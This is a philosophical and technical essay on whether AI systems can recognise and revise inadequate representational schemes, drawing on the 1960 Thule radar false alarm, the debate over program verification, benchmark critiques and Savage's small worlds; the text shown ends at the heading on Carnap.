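# Whether AI systems can assess their own representational schemes against the unbounded world

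## What it means to assess a representational scheme

An AI system represents the world using a limited set of categories, variables and relations, called its representational scheme. A program that sets drug doses may describe patients only by weight, age and sex. A driving system may sort everything its cameras detect into cars, pedestrians, cyclists and road signs. The scheme is distinct from the particular claims the system makes in it, such as that a patient weighs 70 kilograms. Engineers have many ways of getting a system to catch mistakes in its claims. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether a system can also discover that its scheme is inadequate, in a world that comes with no fixed list of contents, and whether it would need a body, or something to lose, to do so. The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith presented an early version of the problem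 in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) to a congress of physicians concerned with accidental nuclear war, using a false alarm at a radar station as his opening example.

### The false alarm at Thule

In the autumn of 1960, the first station of the US Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) began operating at Thule, Greenland. Its antennas sent out two flat beams, at 3.5 and 7 degrees above the horizon. When an object crossed the beams, a computer used its position, course and speed to calculate its trajectory and predict where it would land. According to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official history for the Air Defense Command, the Air Force required in 1957 that the system reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena, but did not mention the moon.

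On 5 October, days after the Thule radar station started up, the moon rose in front of its radar. The display at NORAD, the air defence headquarters in Colorado, went to alarm level five, the highest level. According to Wright's *The Moon and Nuclear War* (2015), the system reported a 99.9 percent certainty of an attack. A radar measures distance by how long an echo takes to return. An echo from the edge of the Thule search radar's range, about 2,500 nautical miles away, takes about three hundredths of a second, while the moon's took 2.6 seconds. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* described the moon's echo as looking exactly like one from a much nearer missile on the screens.

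Accounts differ on why nobody acted on the alarm. Smith credits common sense, because the system was new, international tension was low, and Khrushchev was in New York. Ray says the staff treated the alarm as false because the computer had produced no predicted points of impact. Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues repeat this explanation in *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a study for the Defense Department. These two official histories are better evidence than Smith's account. The difference matters here because Smith's explanation relies on knowledge that the warning system had no way to represent, while the official one relies on an oddity in the system's own output, which indicated a missile attack but no places where the missiles would land.

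By contrast, a later false alarm at the same headquarters was an error within a scheme. NORAD's routine messages normally gave the number of missiles launched as 000, but in June 1980 2s replaced some of the zeros, so that first 2 and then 200 missiles seemed to be on their way. The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) traces this to a failed 46-cent chip and a badly designed message. The message format could express the right number, so only the digits had to be corrected.

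Scheme inadequacy is a failure that correcting claims within a scheme cannot repair, because the scheme cannot express what matters. The warning system at Thule had no term for a huge, distant, harmless body that rises at predictable times. An operator could reject the system's claim that missiles were coming, but the system would produce the same claim again at the next suitable moonrise.

The case is not entirely clear-cut. McManus (1996), a former radar technician at Thule, writes in his memoir *BMEWS* that the angles, speeds and Doppler readings of the moon echoes did not match the computer's model of a real threat, and that the number of echoes overwhelmed the machine. He is probably reporting what he heard on the station (he places the headquarters inside Cheyenne Mountain, while Ray's history places it in a windowless building at Ent Air Force Base). If he is right, though, the scheme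 could express "not like a missile" but not what the object was. An inadequate scheme can show signs of its inadequacy in its own terms, and a system can use those signs to assess it.

### Program, model and world

Smith used Thule to attack program verification, a branch of computer science whose practitioners try to prove mathematically that programs are correct. His argument rests on a diagram that places a model between the computer (or a program or any other description) and the world. The model is the world as the designers conceived it when they wrote the program. For a traffic light, it includes how much metal a car contains and how long it takes to cross a junction. Smith compares the model to glasses through which the program looks at the world. Logicians have a precise theory of how descriptions correspond to models, but Smith held that there was no theory of how models correspond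 to the world.

A proof of correctness concerns only the left side of the diagram. It requires a specification of what the program should achieve and a program that sets out how, both written in the terms of the model. The proof shows that anything that follows the program will satisfy the specification. Smith wanted to call this "relative consistency", because it establishes that the two descriptions agree, but not whether either fits the world.

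He illustrates the gap with a program for factoring numbers. Given a number C, the program must produce A and B such that A × B = C. The programmer writes a program that tries pairs of numbers until it finds two that work, then proves that it meets this specification. When someone enters 14, expecting 2 and 7, the program returns 1 and 14. The proof is correct, but 1 × C = C for every C, so the program can meet the specification by answering with 1 and C, which it does every time. The programmer adds two conditions, A ≠ 1 and B ≠ 1, but −1 and −14 still pass because their product is also 14. Requiring both numbers to be greater than 1 rules out that answer too, but the programmer must then decide what the program should do with 13, which has no such factors.

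These repairs are all easy to state because the language of arithmetic can already express what the programmer meant. So although the factoring program shows that a valid proof can coexist with a wrong result, its fault is still an error within a scheme. The fault in the 1960 Thule system was worse, because the moon was in neither the specification nor the program. A proof would have shown that the program handled missiles, meteors and the rest as specified, but Smith saw no reason to think it would have revealed the omission.

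Simulation has the same limit. Engineers who cannot test a missile defence in a real war may test it in a simulated one, but they build the simulation from the same model, so anything missing from the model is also missing from the test. Simulated input can differ little from real input inside the computer, as an incident in November 1979 showed. Data from test software that imitated a Soviet attack appeared on NORAD's live warning display. According to an account quoted by the National Security Archive, the president's national security adviser was a minute from calling him when he learned that other warning systems showed no launches. The displayed attack fit the model perfectly, and only a separate source of information about the world revealed that it was false.

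Smith argues that a model cannot be complete, because it works by leaving things out. It includes some details, drops others, and groups what remains into kinds. The drug program, for example, uses the patient's weight and ignores the patient's taste in music. A system that dropped nothing would have too much detail to handle and could not act. People and machines therefore both need partial models to think or compute at all, and a more careful designer would produce a better model but still a partial one. Smith also describes a contract for a refrigerator. It might specify an internal temperature of 3 to 6 degrees, a power limit and a price, but omit that the refrigerator must not fling projectiles when the door opens. It might also demand too much, since a good refrigerator would violate the temperature clause if a customer put a running toaster inside. A description may fail to capture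 the world in several different ways, which Smith's paper does not distinguish.

Actions affect the world itself, not just a system's model of it. A farmer ploughs the actual field, and a program that releases a drug releases it into a whole patient, including everything about the patient that the program ignores. The results do not depend on what the designers thought to include, so a system's omissions can cause harm, but the system can also learn of them. Smith says that to learn this way, an agent needs senses good enough to detect the result, the capacity to assess it, the resources to reconceive the situation, and "the luxury of recovering from minor mistakes and failures". An automatic system for launching nuclear missiles fails the last condition even if it meets the others.

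### Replies from Fetzer and Ladkin

Three years later the philosopher James Fetzer (1988) went further than Smith in *Program verification*. He argued that an algorithm is a logical structure that one can prove things about, while a program is a causal model of the algorithm that runs on a physical machine, and no deduction can guarantee what a physical machine will do. He concluded that complete verification of programs is impossible even in theory. The computer scientist Lawrence Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, finds this argument baffling from a trained logician. He grants that every verification makes assumptions, such as that a cipher is unbreakable, and says that engineers must deal with each assumption somehow, though not necessarily by proof.

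Fetzer's worry also concerns a different gap from Smith's. When chips wear out or wires break, the machine departs from its program. At Thule the radar and the computer were in working order, and a perfect machine with a perfectly verified program would have raised the same alarm.

Peter Ladkin, who works on the safety of computer systems, has answered both men. Verifying a program means comparing it with a specification, and Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, points out that if the specification is a logical truth, a one-step proof shows that the program meets it. This refutes Fetzer's claim that verification is impossible in principle, but every program meets such a specification, so the practical question remains open. Ladkin (1996), in *Limiting Program Verification*, has a more useful proposal, which is to prove "either the hardware has failed or P" instead of P, where P is what the system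 should do. If the system then misbehaves, the hardware must have failed.

Most of the 1996 paper addresses Smith, with three arguments. The first is that some systems have purely mathematical tasks, such as finding the greatest common divisor of two small whole numbers. Their subject matter is mathematics itself, so there is no gap between model and world, and the proof covers everything one could want except hardware failure. Smith had nearly granted this by calling the relation between model and world "relatively unproblematic" in mathematics.

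The second argument adapts Bishop Berkeley's objection to John Locke. On a common reading, Locke held that we perceive only ideas of things, and Berkeley asked how we could then know that an idea resembles its thing. If designers could reach the world only through models, they could never tell whether a model of an aircraft resembled an aircraft. Since they evidently can tell, they must have some access to the world that does not pass through the model, and in at least some cases they could use it to write the specification directly. The argument would be decisive against someone who thought models were our only contact with the world. Smith's remarks on action suggest that he did not think so, since he held that to act is to leave the model behind.

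Ladkin's third argument is his best. Smith had written that every act of categorising does "a certain amount of violence to its subject matter". Ladkin replies that a description can leave something out without distorting its subject. If he says that his jacket is red, the statement is true whether or not he mentions the pockets. This seems right, and Smith should have dropped the word "violence", but his argument does not depend on it. An entirely true description can still omit the one fact a decision depends on, and an omission of that kind was enough to raise the alarm at Thule.

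Smith and Ladkin agree more on the practical point than the tone of Ladkin's paper suggests. Ladkin accepts that a correctness proof does not generally guarantee that a program will do what people intend, but says that software engineers already knew this and that the weak point is the requirements. He also lists the early-warning system and the drug dispenser among the cases where nobody may be able to establish precisely that the system matches its users' intentions. The safety researcher Nancy Leveson, in a column that the blogger egdaylight quotes, reports that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements. Where a system's task concerns the physical or social world, checks that stay within the model cannot certify the model. This part of Smith's thesis survives, and it is substantial, though narrower than "verification is impossible".

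### Where the scheme lies in an AI system

People can read a symbolic program's representational scheme directly, because programmers write down an ontology, the kinds of thing the program recognises, along with relations such as "part of" and rules such as "every organism is mortal". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontology and Information Systems* distinguishes errors of commission, such as requiring the Earth to be flat, from errors of omission, such as having no way to represent time. Automated reasoners can search an ontology for contradictions. In a bare taxonomy, the only fault they can find is a loop, where A is a kind of B and B is a kind of A. An omission need not produce a contradiction, so a program can pass every such check and still be unable to represent the moon. What counts as an omission also depends on the program's purpose. An ontology for drug synthesis may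 work well without the concept of a drug interaction, but a program for prescribing drugs needs it.

Training gives a neural network its representational scheme by adjusting a very large number of numerical weights. The distinctions the network learns to draw are patterns in its internal activity, which researchers can recover only in part. Developers may also set some of the scheme by hand. A typical image classifier, for example, has one output for each label on a list and turns the outputs into probabilities that add up to one, so it divides the probability among those labels even when a picture shows something not on the list. A language model, which generates text piece by piece, has no such list of kinds. It can combine word fragments into new words, and a user can give it new categories in a prompt. Its scheme therefore has two layers, the learned distinctions and the categories it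 spells out in text. The second can change without the first, since the weights ordinarily stay fixed during a conversation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes the view that large language models are models of language and not of the world, in which case the learned distinctions would concern only words. Many researchers disagree, arguing that a network must track some of the world's features to predict text about the world well enough.

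A robot's representational scheme includes its hardware as well as its software. Its sensors limit what it can describe, its joints limit what it can try, and its software tracks positions, shapes and objects. Smith imagines an industrial robot that builds a three-dimensional representation of a wheel coming down a conveyor belt and reaches for it. The claws close on the wheel only if the wheel is where the representation puts it, and cameras or force sensors can detect the result. This tests the model against the world, but a failed grip doesn't show whether the scheme or a measurement was wrong. If the software describes every object as rigid and the wheel is made of soft rubber, the force sensor registers the same failure as it would if the robot had misjudged the distance by a centimetre.

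### Four tasks

"Assessing a scheme" can refer to four different tasks: noticing that something does not fit, diagnosing the scheme as the cause, revising the scheme, and treating every scheme as answerable to the world. Confusing these tasks leads to mistaken arguments about AI. An example from Smith can illustrate all four. Many traffic lights change when a detector under the road senses metal, but a bicycle often has too little iron to trigger it, so a cyclist can be left waiting at a red light that never turns green.

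The controller of such a light gets the same reading from a waiting cyclist as from an empty road, so it cannot tell that it is missing anyone. Suppose the city adds a camera that counts everything crossing the stop line. The controller can now compare the camera's record with the detector's, and on some mornings it finds that road users the detector never registered crossed on red. If it flags the mismatch, it has done the first task.

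Diagnosing a mismatch takes more than detecting it, because it has many possible causes. The detector may be broken, the camera may be counting shadows, or the sensitivity may be too low. These are all faults within the scheme. The controller can test whether the sensitivity is too low by raising it. Suppose it then detects steel bicycles but also cars in the next lane, and no setting detects the bicycles without the cars. This suggests that the problem is the scheme itself, because the controller has been treating "enough metal over the wire" as though it meant "someone is waiting".

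To revise the scheme, the controller has to come up with a replacement, such as one with a category for cyclists that has its own means of detection and crossing time. The mismatch shows only that something is crossing, not whether the useful new category is bicycles, light vehicles, or people in a hurry.

The fourth task, treating the scheme as answerable to the world, begins after the repair. Smith once saw a tractor caught in the middle of a junction because the lights gave it no more time than they gave a car. A controller with new categories for cars and bicycles would fail the tractor too. To meet this standard, it would have to keep looking for misfits after solving the bicycle problem, and treat its new categories as no more reliable than the old ones. This standing policy comes closest to what Smith later called judgment, which he thought also required caring about getting things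 right.

BMEWS shows that people can recognize an error without being able to explain it, and can explain it before they have a remedy. Staff at NORAD discounted the alarm because no impact predictions followed, which they could do without knowing what the radar had detected. According to Time, Brainerd Holmes, who was in New Jersey, worked out the cause from a description of the signals over the telephone. Engineers at RCA, the main contractor, then had to devise a remedy, which McManus calls the "Moon Gater". Operators switched it on when the almanac forecast a moonrise in the radar's field. It shifted the receivers' frequency every second and a half, so that the moon's echo, which took 2.6 seconds to return, reached a receiver tuned to a different frequency. This left the radar slightly detuned.

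The engineers made each fix after the false alarms it addressed, and the fix for the moon did not prepare the system for other causes. According to Ray, the next false alarms came from electrical interference, some of it from vehicles driving near the antennas, and later ones came from satellites and their debris, for which the engineers installed another modification in July 1961.

A system's scheme can also be improved without the system noticing or diagnosing a problem. For example, a developer can improve an image classifier's scheme by retraining it with a longer list of labels. Similarly, at Thule, people noticed and diagnosed the problem, then redesigned the system by adding a filter to its computer.

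## The ways in which the world exceeds any description

People who call the world unbounded may mean any of four things. The world may hold more facts than a system can store. There may be more correct ways of dividing it into kinds than any one scheme uses. Things may happen that are not on any list made in advance. And the world contains the system itself, so whatever the system does changes the thing it is describing. Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the others, and each claim creates problems for different tasks. For example, limited storage does not explain why the early-warning radar at Thule mistook the rising moon for a missile attack in 1960, since a table of moonrise times takes up very little space.

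### More facts than a system can store

A system with too little memory has to neglect something. *Learning in a Small/Big World* (Leung, 2026) works out when neglect is the best policy. In the model, the world is in one of N possible states, and a learner repeatedly guesses which one, receiving a noisy signal after each guess. With unlimited memory, the learner could keep a probability for every state, revise these probabilities by Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating on evidence) and eventually settle on the truth. Leung's learner has only M memory states, each with a fixed guess, and each signal can move it from one memory state to another.

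Leung calls a world small when N is small relative to M. In very small worlds, the limited learner almost always makes the same guess as the unlimited one. In big worlds, the limited learner can do best by ignoring some states completely, especially those that are unlikely or that the signals give little information about. If someone judges their own ability and a teammate's from the team's results, but never considers that their own ability might be low, they will blame the teammate for every bad result. Two people who both make this mistake can disagree forever, even if they see the same results.

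Too little memory can therefore keep a learner from noticing that something doesn't fit. The overconfident person has an explanation ready for each bad result, so every result seems to fit. But Leung's learner is neglecting part of a scheme that could express the truth. "My ability is low" was on the list of states from the start, and more memory would let the learner consider it.

### More ways to divide the world than a scheme uses

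Extra memory does not help when a system has divided its subject in a way that hides what matters. *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman, 2022) uses the example of a car. Someone who sees a car as transport divides it into an engine, wheels and other parts that move it. Someone who wants to fry eggs on the hot engine block would divide it differently, and although both divisions are correct, neither follows from the other.

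A diagnostic program can miss problems that involve things its description of the world leaves out. A program that finds faults in cars works through the parts it recognises, so if the car won't start, it may infer that the battery is dead. Suppose instead that the owner cooks eggs on top of the engine and complains that they cook unevenly. The program could test every part on its list, find them all in order and conclude that nothing is wrong, because its variables don't include how heat spreads across the top of the engine.

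The people testing a system can make the same mistake if their test divides the world as the system does. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, argue that this happens when researchers treat benchmarks as measures of general ability. A benchmark is a dataset with a scoring method that a research community adopts to compare systems. The paper's title comes from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the whole wide world. The museum has a Carrot Room and a room for things you find on a wall, and its last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outdoors.

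One of Raji and colleagues' two cases is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that its creators presented as covering the visual world. The labels came from 12 branches of WordNet, an English word database built for another purpose. In the 2011 version, 45 percent of the photographs came from the United States and 1 percent from China. Raji and colleagues cite de Vries and colleagues' finding that searching for the photographs in Hindi would have produced very different pictures of a wedding, and even of a spice. The other case is GLUE, a set of English-language tests of "general language understanding". Its creators asked colleagues informally for ideas, received 30 proposals, and kept eight or nine after dropping those with licensing problems, awkward formats or too little room for improvement.

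A finite test can certify claims about a larger collection if it samples that collection at random. An inspector can pick a few hundred bolts at random from a factory's output and estimate how many of the rest are faulty, because the output is a definite collection and every bolt in it could have been picked. Everything a person might want to know about a picture does not form a definite collection, so nobody can sample it at random, and a test like ImageNet cannot certify generality this way. A high score on ImageNet supports a prediction about similar pictures, but what counts as similar depends on how its creators chose and labelled the pictures. A developer who uses only this test will not find a fault that the classifier and the test share. Adding more photographs helps with the gaps someone has thought of, but Raji and colleagues say that building more rooms would not solve the museum's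 problem.

None of this shows that an AI system lacks general ability. Systems have become far more capable since 2021, and a system could have any degree of generality even if no benchmark could prove it. Raji and colleagues still recommend benchmarks for well-defined tasks, and suggest audits, adversarial tests and close study of errors for broader questions.

### Possibilities that no list contains

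In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage published the theory of rational choice now known as Bayesian decision theory. It begins with a list of possible states of the world, a list of acts, and the consequence of each act in each state. Savage showed that people whose preferences follow certain consistency rules choose as though they had assigned a probability to every state and a value to every consequence, then picked the act with the highest expected value.

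Savage's example is an omelette. Five good eggs are in a bowl, and a sixth, which may be rotten, is still in its shell. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to check it, or throw it away. The egg's two possible states, good or rotten, and the three acts give six consequences. If the cook does not know whether one rotten egg would ruin a six-egg omelette, Savage splits each state in two, which makes four. He thought this method would work in general. It works for any doubt the cook can put into words, but it cannot add a state that has not occurred to the cook.

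Savage limited the theory to what he called small worlds. *Making decisions in large worlds* explains that he used two proverbs to distinguish these from large worlds. In a small world you can always look before you leap, while in a large world there are bridges you cannot cross until you come to them. In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, the economist Ken Binmore (2017) points out that Savage called using the theory outside small worlds "preposterous", and thinks many of Savage's successors have forgotten the warning. Savage's rules test whether someone's judgments are consistent with each other, but not whether they are accurate. He expected people to start from gut feelings, work out what they would believe after every piece of news they might receive, and adjust their judgments until those judgments were consistent. This requires knowing in advance what the news might be.

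Binmore concludes that in a large world a surprise may call for more than Bayesian updating. Someone who thought one event more likely than another may reasonably reverse that opinion after rethinking the matter, even if Bayes' rule would not have reversed it. His main example of such a surprise is the credit crunch of 2007–2008.

Savage's distinction does not separate the difficulty of having too many possibilities to consider from that of facing possibilities nobody has listed. He wrote that nobody could play chess by thinking through every possibility before moving, but chess presents only the first difficulty, because its rules determine every possible position. The biologist and philosopher Johannes Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, calls a world small if all its problems are well defined, however many there are. This definition separates the two difficulties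 and makes chess a small world.

The philosopher Kyle Stanford sees unlisted possibilities as a standing problem for science. His Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, starts with an easier problem. Children who play more violent video games may be more aggressive in the playground because of the games, but bullying or neglect at home could also cause both the playing and the aggression. Investigators who can list these explanations can look for evidence that separates them. Stanford's problem of unconceived alternatives concerns explanations that nobody has listed. In his view, scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that the evidence of their day supported equally well, so today's scientists are probably missing some too. Binmore gives a good example, though he uses it to make his own point. Nobody blames Newton for not considering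 that speeds close to that of light do not simply add up. At the speeds Newton could measure, the correct rule gives almost exactly the same answers as simple addition.

Critics have replied that individual scientists may overlook a theory even if science as a whole does not. Ruhmkorff (2011), in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, considers two answers to this criticism and finds neither convincing. He also argues that Stanford has not shown that today's theories are likely to have plausible overlooked rivals. Dellsén argues in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals* that the likelihood depends on factors such as how scientific communities are organised and how long a theory's rivals have had to emerge. This seems the most useful way to put it, since failing to find a rival is stronger evidence that none exists after a long search by people who think differently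 from one another. A thousand copies of one AI model would probably make a poor community for such a search, because they would all have learned the same distinctions.

Unlisted possibilities mainly make it harder for a system to revise its scheme. It can test every scheme it has thought of, find that all of them fail, and still have no replacement. Roli and colleagues argue that an algorithm can never overcome this obstacle. They begin with a screwdriver, which can tighten a screw, open a can of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window. Nobody can list all its uses in advance, even if they are finite, because they depend on people's goals, their abilities and what else is at hand, which all keep changing.

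Roli and colleagues argue that one use of an object does not imply another. An engine block can drive a car, serve as the chassis of a tractor, hold down papers, store wine bottles in its cylinders or crack coconuts on its corners. Someone who knows only that it makes a good paperweight can infer that it is heavy, but nothing about its corners. The researchers argue that a program can only recombine the objects, properties and rules that its designers supplied, so it cannot find a use that depends on a property the designers left out. Generalising from examples does not help, they say, because someone who concludes from many black ravens that all ravens are black must already have the categories "raven" and "black".

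Roli and colleagues are right that no finite list contains every use of an engine block, but it does not follow that an algorithm cannot find those uses. They accept that a program could work out that an engine block can crack coconuts if it knew that the block has hard, sharp corners, that such corners break breakable things, and that coconuts are breakable. None of these facts is about cracking coconuts on engine blocks. Similarly, a short rule can generate any whole number, though no finite list contains them all. A program with enough general knowledge of weight, shape and hardness could find many uses that nobody had listed. Their argument still applies to uses that depend on something the program's general knowledge leaves out. Roli and colleagues compare this to giving sticky tape and a cutter to a child who has only Lego bricks, after which the bricks no longer have a fixed set of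 shapes or ways of joining.

Roli and colleagues also consider the objection that deep learning finds patterns nobody specified. They answer that the training set-up implicitly defines the network's ontology, and that its designers choose what it should maximise. But if everything a trained network produces was implicit in its training, nothing it did could count as new. By the same reasoning, a person's ideas might all be implicit in their genes and upbringing. Roli and colleagues would reply that living things have goals of their own, which shifts the argument from a system's categories to its goals.

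### Agents inside their world

A system that is part of the world can make its description of the world out of date by acting. Suppose the controller of a traffic light gives a side street a longer green. Drivers notice the shorter wait and start using the street, so the controller's records no longer describe the traffic it has to manage.

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, study this situation mathematically. The big world hypothesis holds that the world is bigger than any agent, so an agent may be unable to learn a final best solution and should keep adapting. Earlier researchers often modelled this by imposing a limit on the agent, such as a cap on its memory. Lewandowski and colleagues put the agent inside its environment, so the limit comes from being part of something larger.

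Their environment is computationally universal, meaning that it can run any algorithm, and local, meaning that each small part changes by the same rule, based only on its own state and its neighbours'. One example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which a cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of the eight cells around it. An agent in such a world is a pattern occupying a finite number of cells. Some cells hold its input, some its output and the rest its internal state. The rule that runs the grid also runs the agent.

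An agent with ten internal cells can be in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different internal states. If its input never changes, it must return to an earlier state within 1,024 steps and then repeat itself. Adding cells raises this limit but never removes it, while the grid around the agent is unbounded and can run computations that never repeat. However large the agent grows, there are sequences of behaviour it cannot produce. It also sees the grid only coarsely, because its inputs cannot be arbitrarily small and the grid may take several steps for each step the agent takes.

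A small agent can still have an adequate representational scheme. In the Game of Life, it could have exactly the right categories, black cells and white cells, and know the exact rule, but it would still not know the colour of most cells. This limits how far ahead it can predict, because what happens at one cell in 100 steps depends on cells up to 100 places away. To predict that far, it will usually have to group cells into larger patterns, which discards differences that may matter later. An agent inside the world that treats every scheme as answerable to the world therefore never reaches a final check, and each check uses some of the limited capacity it needs for everything else.

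To measure how well an agent keeps adapting, Lewandowski and colleagues define a quantity called interactivity:

interactivity = K(future) − K(future given past)

Here "past" is the sequence of the agent's inputs and outputs before the present moment, "future" is the sequence after it, and K is the length of the shortest program that produces a sequence. An agent that repeats one action forever scores close to zero because its future is already simple. An agent that acts at random also scores close to zero, because knowing its past does not make its future easier to describe. A high score requires behaviour that is complicated but learnable from the past. The researchers prove that the highest score an agent can reach grows with its capacity.

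No program can compute K in general, so prediction error is used instead. One predictor keeps learning as the agent acts, a second stays frozen, and the score is the frozen predictor's squared error minus the learning predictor's. An agent maximising this score provably does worse if it stops learning. This is not very surprising, because once the learning predictor stops learning, the two errors are equal and the score is zero by definition. The theorem shows that the measure rewards continual learning, but not that every agent in a big world needs to keep learning.

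In the experiment, the agent had no external environment. It saw only its own previous action, a list of 1,000 numbers, and had to choose actions that the learning predictor could predict and the frozen one could not. When a deep linear network, whose layers only multiply and add, chose the actions, the agent kept its score up by producing a slowly changing wave. Making the network wider raised the score slightly, and making it deeper raised it a lot. A ReLU network, a common nonlinear type that sets negative values to zero between layers, soon collapsed and produced actions with no predictable structure.

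This result is striking because nonlinear networks can represent far more than linear ones, but the predictor was itself linear, which may have favoured the linear network. The experiment also provides little evidence about revising a scheme, because the agent described everything in the same 1,000 numbers throughout, even as it kept changing its behaviour and predictions.

### Jaeger's argument that an algorithm's model is its world

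Jaeger holds that living things inhabit a large world and algorithms a small one. His argument has five premises:

1. An algorithm deals only with its own code, the computing environment it runs in, and data in a format that the code accepts.
2. People outside the algorithm supply this format, along with the goal the algorithm serves.
3. Everything the algorithm can encounter is therefore a variable or a rule in a single formal system. As Jaeger puts it, "the algorithm's model of the world is its world".
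4. Every problem in such a world is well defined, with a starting state, a target state and a finite set of possible computations between them.
5. Most problems in the physical world are not well defined, and defining one means first deciding what is relevant to it.

He concludes that an algorithm cannot change its frame of reference, because it has only one. If so, an AI system could keep correcting claims within its scheme but could never find the scheme itself inadequate.

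Jaeger supports the last premise with a regress. To determine what is relevant, an algorithm would have to search through possibilities, but setting up that search would already require a way to tell which possibilities were relevant. He adds that even a bacterium escapes this regress, because evolution has given it mechanisms for telling food from poison. But this suggests that a system does not need to search to determine what is relevant. Training can also give a network mechanisms that pick out some features and ignore others, so the regress alone does not distinguish networks from bacteria.

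The third premise is the weakest, because "its world" can mean either what an algorithm can describe or what can affect it. The moon set off the alarm of the computer at Thule, even though the computer could not describe the moon. An AI agent can have a camera, an internet connection, the ability to write and run its own programs, and input that keeps arriving. Such an agent does not know what its next image will show, although Jaeger counts later input as part of the algorithm's small world and says that nothing in that world is ever hidden from it. The agents that Lewandowski and colleagues describe are also algorithms, and each sees only a small part of a world that continues independently of it.

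Jaeger answers that cameras and motors are interfaces whose rules people have to supply, whereas an organism grows its own senses. The program does receive a grid of numbers whatever is in front of the camera, but that format leaves a great deal open. Even a black-and-white image of ten by ten pixels can take 2¹⁰⁰ forms, or about 10³⁰, and any set of those images could serve as a category, though the designers will have named very few such categories. A format does exclude some things, as when the traffic light's metal detector often missed bicycles. An agent with tools may be able to get round such a limit by using another instrument.

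*Emergence of Organisms* describes a floor-sweeping robot that runs into an obstacle and dents its aluminium body. The dent happens to fit bumps on the floor near the recharging sockets, so the robot can now reach them faster. If it timed its trips, this input from the world could let it notice the improvement without having any category for dents, though explaining the improvement would be harder. Roli and colleagues describe a similar difficulty for a robot that needs to open a coconut and has only an engine block. It might bump into the block and find that it is hard and sharp, but it would have no way of knowing that this matters more than the fact that the block can slide to the left. They say that finding the whole solution would take "blind luck", since the robot could not tell whether each step brought it closer. This is a reason to expect the search to be slow, but it may still succeed.

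Jaeger's conclusion about systems with sensors, tools and continuing input requires the extra premise that no category a program builds from its given input formats and operations can be adequate to something its designers left out. The arguments about screwdrivers and engine blocks show only that nobody can write down all the categories beforehand. Human science also counts against the premise. Our eyes do not respond to radio waves, but astronomers built instruments that turn them into charts and images. They formed new categories for what they found, even though the radio dish, unlike their eyes, did not grow from their own cells.

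Jaeger could reply that the astronomer had a reason to care what the dish picked up. In *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026), an episode of the podcast Brain Inspired, he still treats the ability to judge which problems are relevant as a fundamental difference between organisms and AI. That reply relies on his separate argument from self-maintenance, which holds that things matter only to a system that has to keep itself alive.

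## Whether anyone can compare a scheme with the world itself

Nobody can compare a representational scheme with a world that no one has described, because saying where the scheme is wrong requires describing the world, and any description uses categories. A walker can check a map against the ground and report that it leaves out a stream, but that report relies on a scheme that counts streams, rather than degrees of dampness in the soil, as things. A second description might correct the first, but it would use categories too.

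People and computers both face this difficulty. Philosophers were working on it long before anyone built an AI system, and they disagree about how much it matters.

### Kant on the conditions of experience

Immanuel Kant argued in the eighteenth century that the most basic part of our scheme needs no check, because no experience could count against it. In his view, the mind arranges whatever it perceives in space and time, and connects events as causes and effects. Nobody could perceive an object that was nowhere, so nobody could find evidence that objects are not in space. Kant accepted that, as a consequence, we know things only as they appear to us under these conditions, never as they are in themselves. The AI researcher David Windridge has applied Kant's ideas to robots that learn by acting.

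Kant thought that universal principles of reason fixed these conditions once and for all. The philosopher Don Ross (2023), in *A flexible, sloppy blob*, points out that Kant was wrong about geometry. Kant treated Euclid's geometry, in which the angles of a triangle always add up to 180 degrees, as the only rational one, but general relativity describes space and time with a different geometry. As a second example, Ross notes that people naturally track objects, and most sciences describe objects with properties and relations, yet the most general laws of physics are about fields, which behave very differently from objects.

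Physicists made both discoveries starting from the ordinary human scheme. They used clocks, telescopes and photographic plates, and described what these did in ordinary terms. So people can use a scheme to find out that one of its basic categories does not apply everywhere. A Kantian could reply that physicists still see their instruments in ordinary space. That may be so, but then the way people perceive stays fixed, and they can still revise the categories they use to describe the world.

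### Neurath's boat

If every part of a scheme is open to revision, people have to revise it while they are using it. Otto Neurath (1932), in *Protocol Sentences*, compared them to "sailors who must rebuild their ship on the open sea". They can replace any plank, but only while standing on others. Rudolf Carnap, a fellow member of the Vienna Circle of philosophers and scientists, had suggested that some observation reports need no verification and could serve as a fixed starting point.

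Neurath's counterexample is a scholar called Kalon, who can write with both hands at once. Kalon writes with his left hand that he saw only a table in the room at 3:16, and with his right hand that he saw only a bird. Scientists cannot keep both reports, so they must sometimes throw out an observation, just as they sometimes throw out a law.

Neurath then imagines a sorting machine whose gears embody the laws and reports scientists have accepted so far. Someone feeds in a new report, and a bell rings if it contradicts the rest. Someone must then replace the report or rebuild the machine, and Neurath says it does not matter who. The bell helps scientists with the first of the four tasks, noticing that something does not fit. It does not help with diagnosis, because it rings the same way whether the fault lies in the new report, an old law, or the terms both use.

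The bell also does not ring if the whole system is consistent but false. The world can affect Neurath's system only through new reports, which someone has to write in a language the machine can process. That language can still be enough to expose an error. The 1960 false alarm at Thule would have rung the bell, because the computer indicated a missile attack but predicted no points of impact, and it had terms for both.

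Zovko and Renić (2024), in *Neurath's Ship Metaphor*, object that shipbuilders can replace a hull plank by plank only in a dock, not at sea. Neural networks have something like a dock, since developers usually change a network's weights in a separate round of training, not while people are using it. But the developers choose the training data and judge the results using their own categories, so retraining does not give anyone a view from outside every scheme.

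### Carnap on choosing a framework

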